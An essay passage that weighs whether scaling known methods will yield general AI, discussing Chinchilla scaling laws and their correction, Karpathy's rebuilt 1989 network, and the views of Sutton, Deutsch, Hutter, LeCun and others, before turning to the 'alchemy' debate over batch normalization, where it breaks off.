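The Bitter Lesson is a historical generalisation, but language models also have a numerical version of it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

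L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, since nobody can know exactly what a writer will put next. The other two terms are the extra error from a limited number of parameters and a limited amount of text. The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

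A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens therefore has an error of

1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94 before rounding the terms.

With ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text, the error is 1.69 + 0.04 + 0.09, or about 1.81. Compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so this improvement takes a hundred times as much compute.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their results by training a model much larger than any they had used to derive them. An earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens of text. According to the formula, Gopher's limited size added about 0.05 to its error and its limited training text added about 0.25, so it had far too many parameters for the amount of text. The team then trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the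 text. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests.

The constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published graph, and found that the formula fitted those results badly. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded one exponent too much, and their fitting program had stopped before it found the best values. They would also have needed about 600,000 training runs to justify error margins as narrow as the ones they reported.

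| | Published constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| **Lowest possible error (E)** | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| **70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens** | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| **700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens** | 1.81 | 1.89 |

The correction strengthened the practical advice. The corrected formula gives about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used to train Chinchilla, while the published constants implied about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that the main results hold under three ways of counting a model's parameters.

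But the correction changed the estimate of how far improvement can go. The published formula predicts an error of 1.81 for the model in the bottom row, which no model of any size could reach if the corrected floor of 1.82 is right. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) refits the smaller training runs and puts the floor at about 1.9. Developers can use such a curve to plan their next model, but like the Cornish steam engineers before Carnot, they can measure steady progress without knowing its limit.

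Researchers had also made an earlier mistake. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended that a developer with ten times the compute should use 5.5 times as many parameters but only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues later recommended about 3.2 times as much of each. In the meantime, developers had built several very large models with too little training text. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reproduces the older result and traces the disagreement to three details of the experiments, including how Kaplan's team counted the compute in a network's last layer. An Einsteinian can fairly say that a theory would have warned developers, but researchers found and corrected the mistake with more experiments in about two years.

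### What the formula does not predict

The formula predicts a model's average error. An error of 1.94 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14 per cent, and an error of 1.81 means about 16 per cent. It is hard to tell from these figures what the better model will be able to do, such as whether it can write a working program or find a flaw in a proof.

A model can gain an important ability while its average error hardly changes. Suppose that one token in every 100,000 is the answer to a multiplication problem, and that a model gives each of these answers a probability of 1 per cent. If the model learned to multiply perfectly, its error on each answer would fall from 4.6 to zero, but its average error would fall by only 4.6/100,000, or about 0.00005.

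The average can also hide weaknesses. Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla with Jurassic-1, an older model with more than twice as many parameters, on 16 kinds of text. Chinchilla predicted 14 of them better, but it was worse on mathematics problems and on chat about the Ubuntu operating system.

Edisonians can correctly reply that useful abilities have kept appearing as the error fell, often without anyone aiming for them. This is a good reason to expect more. But this pattern is much looser than the formula, because nobody can use it to predict which ability will come next or what it will cost.

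### More compute, and more ways to use it

Even if the formula holds, it describes sharply diminishing returns. With the published constants, the part of the error above the floor falls from 0.25 to 0.12 when compute grows a hundredfold. Halving it again takes another hundredfold increase. The amount of text needed is also a problem. By one of Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates, a model with 10 trillion parameters should be trained on 292 trillion tokens, about 200 times as many as Chinchilla was.

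Developers responded after 2022 by training smaller models on far more text than is optimal under the formula, because a small model takes less compute to run. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,875 per parameter. Training it took slightly more compute than training Chinchilla. Its predicted error is 0.01 higher than Chinchilla's with the formula's published constants, or 0.05 higher with the corrected ones, but it needs only about a ninth as much compute to generate each token.

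AI developers also scaled up reinforcement learning, first with human ratings of chatbots' answers and later with automatic checks of answers to large numbers of mathematics and programming problems. Training with automatic checks doesn't require human-written solutions, so it is less limited by the supply of human text.

From 2024 developers also let models spend much more compute on each answer. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning, in which it can try an approach, notice that it has failed and try another. A simple case shows why this helps. If a model solves a problem in 5 per cent of its attempts and can recognise a correct solution, then the chance that at least one of 60 independent attempts succeeds is

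1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent.

If the model succeeds only once in a million attempts, the same calculation gives it a 0.006 per cent chance of succeeding in 60 attempts, and reinforcement learning has almost no successes to reward. If nothing can check the answers, more attempts only produce more answers to choose from. Both methods therefore work best when the model already has some ability and its answers can be checked.

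These changes support the claim that refinements will keep coming, but they also make that claim harder to test. A sceptic in 2020 could have said that training on text alone would not be enough, and the history since then doesn't show otherwise. Reinforcement learning was decades old by then, so an Edisonian can call its use on language models a refinement, although the large-scale training of models to reason at length was new.

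### A network from 1989

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who was then running AI at Tesla, rebuilt a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had described in 1989, to compare old and new methods directly. The network read handwritten digits from postcodes, had fewer than 10,000 parameters and learned from 7,291 small images. Training had taken three days on a 1989 workstation, but took 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop.

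Karpathy then added modern methods one after another and counted the mistakes on 2,007 test images.

| Version of the network | Mistakes |
|---|---|
| **1989 design, rebuilt** | 82 |
| **With a modern way of measuring error** | 87 |
| **And a modern rule for adjusting the parameters** | 72 |
| **And training images shifted by up to a pixel** | 43 |
| **And dropout, which randomly switches off units in training** | 32 |
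| **And about seven times as many training images** | 24 |

Thirty-three years of research removed about 60 per cent of the mistakes without any more data, though training took four times as long. Extra data alone, with the 1989 methods, reduced the mistakes from 82 to 54. After that Karpathy ran out of easy improvements. He concluded that he would have needed a bigger network, and therefore a bigger computer, to get much further in 1989. He was also struck by how familiar the 1989 paper looked. It describes choosing a network, a data set and a measure of error, then adjusting the parameters step by step, much as researchers do now.

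In *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, Karpathy concluded more broadly from this that progress had come from tens of thousands of small insights that nobody sees, rather than from a single great one. He thought that LeCun, in 1989, would have recognised the design and training method of AlexNet, the network that greatly improved image recognition in 2012. He gave much of the credit for AlexNet to the thousands of engineers who had made chips faster and hard drives bigger, and to those who had built the tools for collecting and labelling images.

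The experiment is good evidence that a method can remain recognisable for decades while its results improve enormously. But Karpathy was bound to find continuity because he started from an ancestor of today's networks. Most AI research from 1989 has no such descendants, and someone choosing a method to refine that year would not have known which to pick. Reading digits is also a narrow task with a known right answer. Karpathy got worse results on it with a small transformer than with the older design, so nobody could have recognised the transformer's importance from this test.

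### Sutton's doubts about language models

Many people use the Bitter Lesson to justify scaling up language models, but Sutton does not think these models will become general AI. In the 2025 interview, published as Patel's *Richard Sutton*, he argued that language models learn what people have said in various situations, while animals learn by acting and seeing what happens. He also argued that a language model in ordinary use has no goal that would make one reply better than another, and that unexpected events don't change its parameters. He considers this a serious defect because the world is too big for anyone to teach a system everything in advance. For example, a new employee has to learn what a particular client likes, which isn't in any training set.

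Patel answered that imitation could provide a starting point. A model trained on a large amount of text gets some answers right, he said, and reinforcement learning can then build on those successes. He pointed to models trained this way that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Sutton replied that mathematics consists of working out the consequences of assumptions, whereas facts about the world have to be learned from experience. He added that researchers who started from human knowledge had always ended up locked into it, though he admitted he was speculating about the reason.

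Patel's argument about starting points is stronger than Sutton's. Reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes succeeds, and a model trained on human text sometimes succeeds on a vast range of problems. No system that learned without human text comes close to the best language models at general tasks. Sutton can cite AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go without any human games and beat its predecessors, but games have simple rules and a clear winner.

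Sutton also said in June 2026 that generative AI is incapable of real discovery because it can imitate but cannot evaluate its own output, according to The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton’s new venture is a bet against today’s AI models*. Language models have since proved famous conjectures, which is evidence against that claim. His point about learning on the job is harder to dismiss. Developers still do most of a model's training before they release it, and a model usually keeps what it learns about a client as notes rather than as changes to its parameters. It is still unclear whether notes are enough.

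Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* describes a related worry about reliability, from a paper by the economist Joshua Gans. He accepts that scaling works but argues that users will keep running into unpredictable errors because of the inspection paradox. For example, if the gaps between buses alternate between 5 and 15 minutes, the average gap is 10 minutes. But a passenger who arrives at a random time has a three-in-four chance of landing in a long gap, so the average gap that passengers experience is 12.5 minutes. Similarly, users' questions tend to fall into the largest gaps in a model's knowledge, so the model seems less reliable to them than its average score suggests. This is a reason not to trust averages, but it doesn't show that the gaps will stop shrinking.

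Sutton acted on his doubts in July 2026, when he and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes him as saying that current deep learning methods need "not more tweaks, but fundamentally new ideas". In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. His alternative is still mostly a plan. In a talk that July, he admitted that he cannot yet build the system he has designed, according to 胡 (2026) in the Chinese report *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*.

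The Bitter Lesson does not settle whether known methods are enough, because Sutton, who wrote it, gives the Einsteinian answer. He told Patel that language models use massive computation but also build in a great deal of human knowledge, and that something that learns from experience may overtake them for that reason. He also called the lesson "an empirical observation about a particular period in history", which need not hold for the next seventy years.

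### If a new paradigm is needed after all

Some people who expect general AI soon have a fallback argument in case known methods are not enough. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that a missing idea would probably not cause much delay. He estimates the wait for an idea of a given size from the time since the last one that large. The transformer is nine years old, so he expects the next advance of that size in about nine years. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives a wait of sixteen years for an advance as large as deep learning.

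Alexander's rule is Lindy's Law, which holds that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. In its usual form, if the last such advance was T years ago, the chance of waiting more than t years for the next is

T / (T + t).

An advance as big as the transformer has a 25 per cent chance of coming within three years, since the chance of a longer wait is 9/12, or 75 per cent. An advance as big as deep learning has a 25 per cent chance of coming within about five years. Alexander points out that this is as soon as many people expect general AI from language models alone.

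He also expects developers to put a new idea to use quickly. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computers. As long as language models keep improving, they have little reason to try anything else. If progress stops, they will test existing proposals until one works.

Sutton's forecast is close to Alexander's, which shows that someone can believe an idea is missing without expecting a long wait. In IBM's *AIに学習を教えた男によれば、人間レベルの知能は思っているよりも近い*, a Japanese-language article based on an interview with him, he says that breakthroughs are still needed but gives human-level AI a one-in-four chance within five years and an even chance within fifteen.

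But the formula also gives a 25 per cent chance that the next advance as big as the transformer will take more than 27 years, and the same chance that one as big as deep learning will take more than 48. Alexander's own list of landmarks has a 43-year gap, from 1967 to 2010. He thinks the growing number of researchers, and eventually of AI systems doing research, will shorten the wait, which is reasonable if they are looking in the right places. The extra research would help less with an idea that makes results worse at first, because a few months of testing would miss it.

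## The argument that something fundamental is missing

People who think known methods will fall short of general AI disagree about what is missing. Some think nobody has a theory of what intelligence is. Others think researchers still need several large ideas about learning and thinking, which may or may not add up to a theory. Some prominent builders of neural networks want a different design and expect to find it by experiment. Sutton is one of them, with his plan for agents that learn from experience.

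### A theory of intelligence

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who helped found the theory of quantum computing, made an almost purely Einsteinian case in *Creative Blocks* (Oxford Martin School, 2012), an essay for the magazine Aeon. He is sure that general AI is possible, because a computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical object, including the brain. Yet he wrote that nobody in 2012 was any better at programming a general AI than Alan Turing would have been.

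Deutsch starts with how customers tell programmers what they want. For a program that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, a customer can list every input with its correct output, or give the rule, which is to multiply by nine, divide by five and add 32. He then imagines ordering a program that produces a new explanation of dark matter, good enough for a physics journal. The customer can't list the acceptable answers, because an explanation on the list would no longer be new. The customer can't give the rule either, because a rule for creating explanations is what the programmers are supposed to write. Deutsch concludes that the programmers need a philosophical theory of how minds create explanations, which would let them tell whether a program has this ability without running it. He allows that a single idea might be missing, but thinks it would have to be "one of the best ideas ever".

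Deutsch overlooks another way to specify a program, which is to describe how its output will be checked. Mathematicians can recognise a proof that they could not have found, so they can ask for a proof of an open conjecture. Developers train language models on this principle, and the models have since proved famous conjectures. Deutsch could reply that people supplied both the conjectures and the rules of proof, and that nobody has a checker for explanations of dark matter. That reply is fair, but it narrows his claim from creativity in general to problems whose answers are hard to check.

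In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, the cognitive scientist Herbert Roitblat (2025) writes that anyone who passed school algebra can solve E = mc² for one of its terms, but Einstein needed a new way of thinking about mass and energy to write the equation down. Roitblat lists 17 things that people contribute to a language model, including the training data, the number of layers and the wording of the prompt, and only one that the machine contributes, the adjustment of its parameters. He calls this dependence on people "anthropogenic debt" and thinks a general AI would have to do all these things for itself.

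One of Roitblat's examples asks whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two opposite corners are cut off. A computer could try one arrangement after another, but would have to start again for a larger board. Opposite corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so dominoes can't cover this board or any larger one with an even number of squares on each side. Roitblat argues that people solve such insight problems by finding a new way to represent them, and that no known method of adjusting parameters does this. A language model can repeat the chessboard solution because people have published it, but he did not expect models to solve insight problems whose answers nobody knew.

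The new proofs count against that prediction. Roitblat warns that a correct answer does not reveal how a system found it, since a student may have known only the answer key, but no answer key existed for these conjectures. AI systems also do a growing share of AI research, so they have begun to reduce some of the debt. His argument is still strong where people choose the problem and decide what would count as solving it. He admits that he has no full theory of general intelligence, so he can't measure the gap he describes.

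### A theory that nobody can run

Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, published a theory of ideal intelligence in 2000. It describes an imaginary agent called AIXI, which acts, observes and receives rewards in a world it knows nothing about. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) says the theory appears to be the first sound and complete mathematical theory of rational intelligence. He calls his approach top-down because he starts from a definition and derives the agent, while most AI researchers extend existing algorithms.

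AIXI considers every computer program that might be producing what it observes, and discards those that contradict its observations so far. Each remaining program gets a weight of

2^(−length in bits),

so simpler explanations count for more. AIXI then picks the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over all these programs according to their weights.

Suppose only two programs remain, one of 10 bits and one of 13, and AIXI has one action left. The shorter program has 2³ = 8 times the weight of the longer one, so their probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. If the shorter program is correct, the left button earns 1 point and the right button earns nothing. If the longer one is correct, the left button earns nothing and the right button earns 10 points. The expected reward is 0.89 points for the left button and 1.11 for the right, so AIXI presses the right button, although it will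 probably earn nothing.

AIXI can handle an example that Deutsch used against the idea that people learn by extending past patterns. The year on every calendar he had seen began with 19, but he was not surprised when it first began with 20. AIXI would also give 2000 a high probability after 1997, 1998 and 1999, because a very short program can print those years by adding one each time. But Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists guess their theories and use evidence only to test them. Deutsch could object that a weighted list of programs gives predictions without explaining anything.

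Nobody can run AIXI, because some programs run for ever without producing an output, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify them all. Even without that problem, there would be too many programs to try, since there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible strings of only 100 bits. Hutter reports that researchers built a workable approximation, which learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without being given the rules.

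The theory itself also has gaps. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that AIXI assumes a computable program produces its world, but AIXI is not computable, so it cannot represent itself as part of that world. AIXI also gives more weight to worlds produced by shorter programs, and a program's length depends on the programming language. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that a bad choice of weights can prevent AIXI from ever learning to act well. For example, if the weights strongly favoured worlds in which any unfamiliar action ends all rewards for ever, AIXI would never try anything new and so would never find out that it was wrong.

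AIXI is a counterexample to the idea that a theory would quickly lead to general AI. An engineer cannot calculate what AIXI would do and then compare a real program with it, whereas Edison could calculate the resistance he needed and measure each filament against it. *From AGI to ASI* notes that training a large network to predict data could in principle approach AIXI's ideal predictions, with planning added on top. That connects present methods to the theory, but doesn't show how much compute they would need to approach it. An Einsteinian can reasonably answer that the missing theory is one of intelligence with limited time and memory.

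### Large ideas that nobody has had

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on the risks of advanced AI, defends what he calls the "conceptual AGI" view in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (TsviBT, 2023). On this view, people will first build general AI by combining a set of significant ideas about intelligence, such as search, probability distributions and gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of parameters that reduces a network's error). He doesn't ask for a complete theory, but he thinks some of the necessary ideas are still missing, though he does not hold this very strongly.

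He sets a high bar for general AI. It must be able to affect the world as much as humanity has, and in the same way, by working out how to work things out. In 2023 he estimated a 3 to 10 per cent chance that it would arrive within about 10 to 15 years, and a 50 per cent chance that it would arrive by around 2075. He called these numbers very rough.

Benson-Tilsen restated his reasons in 2025 in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher. He argued that general intelligence probably requires several ideas about algorithms, and that a computer doesn't contain them by default, just as a pile of steel isn't a bridge. Evolution, he said, found these ideas through an enormous search. He saw no strong evidence that researchers already had most of them, so he thought forecasts of when general AI will arrive should be spread over decades.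 Demski put the chance of general AI by about 2030 at 50 to 60 per cent.

Demski had two main replies. The first was that developers were evidently able to go beyond pure scaling, since they had already changed course twice in a few years, first by training chatbots on human ratings and then by training models to reason at length. The second was that developers don't need to foresee every obstacle, because they can try again if a model lacks some ability, whereas a mistake with a dangerous superintelligence might be final. Demski compared this to whack-a-mole with unlimited retries. He also expected AI to take over routine research and leave people more time for new ideas.

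Benson-Tilsen answered that most researchers never have the kind of idea he means, and that having ten times as much free time doesn't make such ideas come ten times faster. He also doubted that a model could learn the methods of discovery from published text, because mathematicians write down their finished proofs and leave out nearly all the failed attempts and abandoned hunches.

Language models have improved since the debate in a way that favours Demski on one point. He had conceded that they made basic mistakes when he asked them to apply mathematics in an unfamiliar way, and that their proofs of new theorems usually contained a hidden logical error. That is no longer true of the best models. But Benson-Tilsen had asked for more than proofs. In comments on his 2023 essay, he said he didn't expect that AI systems would soon come up with many concepts on their own that mathematicians find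 as interesting as human ones. A proof can rely entirely on existing concepts, and mathematicians can take years to find out which new ones are worth keeping.

Unlimited retries help only if failed attempts give some clue about what to try next. They did when developers used automatic checks to improve models' reasoning, but they may not for the kind of idea Benson-Tilsen has in mind, which does nothing until all its parts are in place.

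### A simple learning method in the brain

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to neuroscience and AI safety, thinks the missing piece may be small. In *Foom & Doom*, his 2025 pair of essays, he argues that human intelligence has a fairly simple core, a learning method that nobody has yet worked out. He holds that about 96 per cent of the brain by volume, including the cortex, starts out with almost no useful knowledge and learns during life. The rest, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, supplies built-in drives and reactions.

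The size of the human genome gives this some support. The genome has about three billion letters, each of which can be one of four, so it holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, and specifying each with a single bit would take about 17,000 times as much information as the genome contains. Genes must therefore build the brain by reusing rules, and experience must supply much of the detail. The cortex also has a broadly similar structure throughout, and in people born blind, reading Braille activates areas that normally process sight.

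But 750 megabytes is a lot of room for special tricks, and even a short recipe can be hard to find. Neuroscientists have studied the cortex for more than a century without agreeing on how it learns. A critic can also say that training a neural network is already a simple, general learning method, and may be good enough even if the brain's is better. Byrnes answers that language models start with a vast amount of human knowledge, whereas people invented language, mathematics and science with no outside teacher to copy. He concludes that the brain's method must be able to do something that imitation cannot. He has a point about where the knowledge came from, but it doesn't follow that a system must be able to start from nothing, since developers can use the human text.

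### A different design

Yann LeCun wants to replace the language model as the core of AI. In early 2025, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he said that making language models larger would not be enough to reach human-level AI (Fortune, 2025).

One of his arguments is about errors. A language model writes one token at a time. If each token has a chance e of sending the answer off course, and nothing brings it back, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is

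(1 − e)ⁿ.

If e, the chance of an error at each token, is one in a thousand, the chance of a correct answer is 37 per cent for 1,000 tokens but only 0.005 per cent for 10,000. The arithmetic is right, but models that reason at length can notice a mistake and correct it. If a model repairs 99 of every 100 errors, e falls to one in 100,000, and the chance of a correct answer at 10,000 tokens rises to about 90 per cent. Agents now finish long software jobs, so the assumption that models can't recover from errors is clearly wrong.

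LeCun proposes a **world model**, a network that predicts how a situation will change after an action. Anyone can predict that a glass falling off a table will break, but nobody can predict where each splinter will land. A network that tries to predict every pixel of a video wastes computation on the splinters. LeCun's design therefore converts the present scene and the later scene into short lists of numbers, which can leave out unpredictable details, and learns to predict the second list from the first. Training has to prevent the network from giving every scene the same list, which would make its predictions perfect but useless. To plan, the system predicts the results of various sequences of actions and picks the sequence with the best predicted result.

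In 2025 LeCun's group at Meta trained a network of this kind, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. It could control an arm in laboratories that did not appear in the recordings, and it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65 to 80 per cent of attempts. This is a real but modest result, and no system of this type comes near language models at programming or mathematics. His supporters can reply that new technologies often start worse than the ones they replace. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company to develop the design.

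Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, is less specific about the design. He told Patel in November 2025 that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and that the field was now going back to research, "just with big computers". His main complaint is that models generalise much worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes the best at it. A second student in his example practises for only 100 hours, also does well, and goes on to have the better career.

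Sutskever described being guided by a sense of what is simple and beautiful, and by what seems fundamental about the brain. He did not expect theory to supply the answer. He said such convictions keep a researcher going when an experiment fails, because the idea may be right and the program may have a bug. This approach could find an idea that makes results worse at first, but the same conviction would also keep a researcher working on a wrong idea.

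Demis Hassabis has put the odds at about even that general AI needs one or two more breakthroughs beyond scaling existing methods. He says Google DeepMind divides its effort roughly equally between scaling and new ideas, which would seem wasteful to someone sure of either answer but makes sense at those odds.

### The survey of AI researchers

Fortune backed up LeCun's remark with a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), which asked its community about 17 topics for a report on the future of the field. In the survey, 76 per cent of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce general AI.

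The survey had 475 respondents. About two-thirds gave a university as their main affiliation, 19 per cent worked in corporate research and about a fifth were students. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55 per cent answered those on reasoning, for example, and 31 per cent answered those on robots and other AI with a body. The 76 per cent represents about 110 people if as few answered the questions on general AI as answered those on robots, and 361 if everyone did.

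The question's wording matters even more than the numbers. Suppose a researcher expects general AI to come from neural networks after ten more years of small improvements to their design and training. She is an Edisonian, but she could truthfully answer that scaling up *current* approaches is unlikely to be enough. A colleague who thinks the whole field is on the wrong track would give the same answer. The question also doesn't define "current approaches", and in early 2025 some would have counted the new reasoning models while others would not.

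In TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy*, zohaibahd reported that researchers doubted the value of "adding more computing power and data" to current models, which is a narrower claim than the one AAAI had asked about. AAAI also asked whether neural networks alone would be enough to reach human-level intelligence. The vast majority said no, according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, and most wanted a large share of symbolic AI, which is based on explicit rules and logic. That answer is much closer to the Einsteinian view that current methods are not enough, although symbolic AI is an old idea. AAAI did not ask in either question whether the missing part would come from theory or from experiment.

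### The abilities said to be missing

All these arguments tend to cite the same missing abilities. The Decoder reported in 2025 that the AAAI panel behind the survey named long-term planning, continual learning and memory for particular events. Hassabis has also mentioned planning and long-term memory. Critics often add that models need far too much data.

**Continual learning** means acquiring new knowledge and skills after the original training without losing old ones. A network with one parameter, w, that outputs w × x for an input x shows why this is hard. Training it to double numbers sets w to 2. Training it next to triple numbers moves w to 3, and it can no longer double. A large network has room for both skills, but training on the new one still changes parameters that the old one depends on. Developers can mix in old examples, which takes extra compute, or leave the parameters unchanged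 and let the model keep written notes.

The researcher's blog post *Continual Learning* calls continual learning the missing piece of general AI. It cites a 2025 attempt by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues to define general AI by human cognitive abilities. Existing models scored about zero on storing long-term memories. In June 2026, *From AGI to ASI* still listed continual learning among the practical limitations of AI. Critics have a stronger case here than for any of the other abilities that AI is usually said to lack, although notes and longer inputs have made the gap matter less in practice.

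**Data efficiency** means learning a lot from little data. Developers trained one small version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, roughly 150,000 times as much text as the perhaps 100 million words a child hears or reads by age thirteen. Demski pointed to the BabyLM Challenge, a contest where researchers train language models on about as many words as a child gets. Contestants have matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by modifying the model's design and training on the same text many times. Benson-Tilsen was unimpressed because GPT-2 was far weaker than the models of 2025.

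Children also learn through their senses. LeCun has estimated that about 10¹⁴ bytes reach a child's brain through the eyes in the first four years, about as much as the text used to train a large language model. By that measure, children aren't short of data. But blind children learn to speak and reason without this visual data, so most of it can't be essential.

A different design can reduce the amount of data needed for narrow tasks. Scientific American describes a system by Jiayuan Mao, then at MIT, that answers questions such as whether a rubber object is behind a green one. It recognises the objects with a neural network and reasons about them with symbolic rules. A pure neural network needed 700,000 examples to reach 99 per cent accuracy, while Mao's system needed a tenth as many. The best general models of 2026 still depend on enormous amounts of text, far more language than a child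 learns from, but they have become very capable despite this.

**Planning** means choosing a long sequence of steps towards a goal and changing it when something goes wrong. This item on the list has become outdated fastest. Models now carry out software projects with hundreds of steps, and few people would have said that when the AAAI panel wrote its report. They are weaker in open-ended work, where somebody has to decide what is worth doing. *From AGI to ASI* still describes robust planning as a limitation.

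Benson-Tilsen criticises people who expect general AI soon for treating such a list as a set of boxes to tick. They say that "we just need" memory or continual learning, and then tick the box when a system first does something similar. AlphaZero, for instance, learned by playing games against itself, but it did not invent the games, as children also do when they play. A critic can abuse the same point by dismissing every success as not the real thing. To avoid both mistakes, people have to say beforehand what a system with the full ability could do.

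### Where each of them stands

| | Sufficiency: are known methods enough? | Source of what is missing | Size | Must people understand intelligence first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Deutsch** | No | Theory | Perhaps one very large idea | Yes |
| **Roitblat** | No | Theory, with experiments to test it | Several insights | Yes |
| **Hutter (in 2012)** | No | Theory, then approximations to it | One theory, many approximations | Yes, in the ideal case |
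| **Benson-Tilsen** | Probably not | Mostly theory | Several large ideas | In large part |
| **Byrnes** | No | Study of the brain, and experiment | One fairly simple method | Only the learning method |
| **LeCun** | No | Experiment, guided by a design | A few large changes | No |
| **Sutskever** | No | Experiment, guided by intuition | Probably a few | Not in full |
| **Hassabis** | Even odds | Mostly experiment | One or two breakthroughs, if any | No |

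People's views on where the missing piece will come from largely match the work they do. LeCun, Sutskever and Hassabis, who run laboratories that build AI systems, think something fundamental is missing and expect to find it by building more systems. Sutton agrees. Deutsch and Hutter, who expect it to come from theory, do theoretical work. This may be because builders know what works, or because people favour the kind of work they are good at.

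In practice, someone who thinks an idea is missing but expects it to be found by experiment will behave much like an Edisonian. They also need computers, engineers and good measurements, but they will want to fund more experiments that depart from the leading design.

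## What theory has contributed to deep learning

Deep learning, which means training neural networks with many layers, has drawn on both theory and experiment. Researchers found some of its most useful methods by trial and error and explained them years later, if at all. They derived a few others from theory.

### The quarrel over alchemy

The best-known complaint about the lack of theory came from Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google. In December 2017 the NIPS conference, the largest in the field, gave him and Benjamin Recht an award for a ten-year-old paper. In his acceptance speech, Rahimi said machine learning had become alchemy, because researchers relied on tricks without knowing why they worked. He read out an email from an engineer whose network's error rate had risen from under 25 per cent to almost 100 per cent after another team changed how some software rounded numbers.

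LeCun replied that inventions usually come before their theories, and he blamed the demand for theory for holding the field back. He wrote that researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because nobody could guarantee that training would find a good solution. They preferred methods whose error is shaped like a bowl, so that a program moving downhill is sure to reach the lowest point. He compared this preference to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you lost them somewhere else.

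He has a point, though early networks also lacked data and computing power. Timothy Nguyen's *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, written at Google DeepMind, describes two expectations from older theory that proved wrong. One was that larger networks would do worse on new examples, because they would fit the quirks of their training data. The other was that training would get stuck in poor solutions. Anyone who relied on these expectations had little reason to build large networks.

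In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi conceded much of the argument. He agreed that "alchemical approaches are important" because they fix immediate problems, and he thought mathematics for its own sake would not help. He wanted more understanding but did not ask for theory to come first. He asked for simple experiments and simple theorems about small parts of a network, so that newcomers could learn what experienced builders knew by intuition.

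Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) compares alchemy with cryptography before Claude Shannon and others gave it a theory. Cryptographers badly needed a theory because a cipher can pass every test its designers think of and still be weak. Builders of image classifiers had less need for one because they could count how many pictures a network labeled correctly.

### Batch normalization

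Rahimi's main example in the speech was batch normalization, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google published in 2015. Training programs usually process examples in batches. For each unit in a layer, batch normalization takes the unit's totals across the batch, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation, a measure of spread. If the totals on four examples are 2, 4, 6 and 8, the average is 5 and the standard deviation is about 2.24, so the new values are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The network then multiplies these by one learned number and adds another, so training can undo the normalization if that lowers the error.

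Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, matched the accuracy of a leading image classifier in a fourteenth of the training steps. *BatchNorm ten years on* (2025), a blog post about a talk by Ioffe, reports that Google had needed a month to train such a network on ordinary processors and that batch normalization eventually cut this to three days.

Ioffe and Szegedy also argued that batch normalization speeds up training by reducing "internal covariate shift", their term for the change in the average and spread of a layer's inputs as training alters the layers before it. Later layers have to keep readjusting to this change. Rahimi asked his audience whether anyone had seen evidence that batch normalization reduced the shift, or that reducing it would help.

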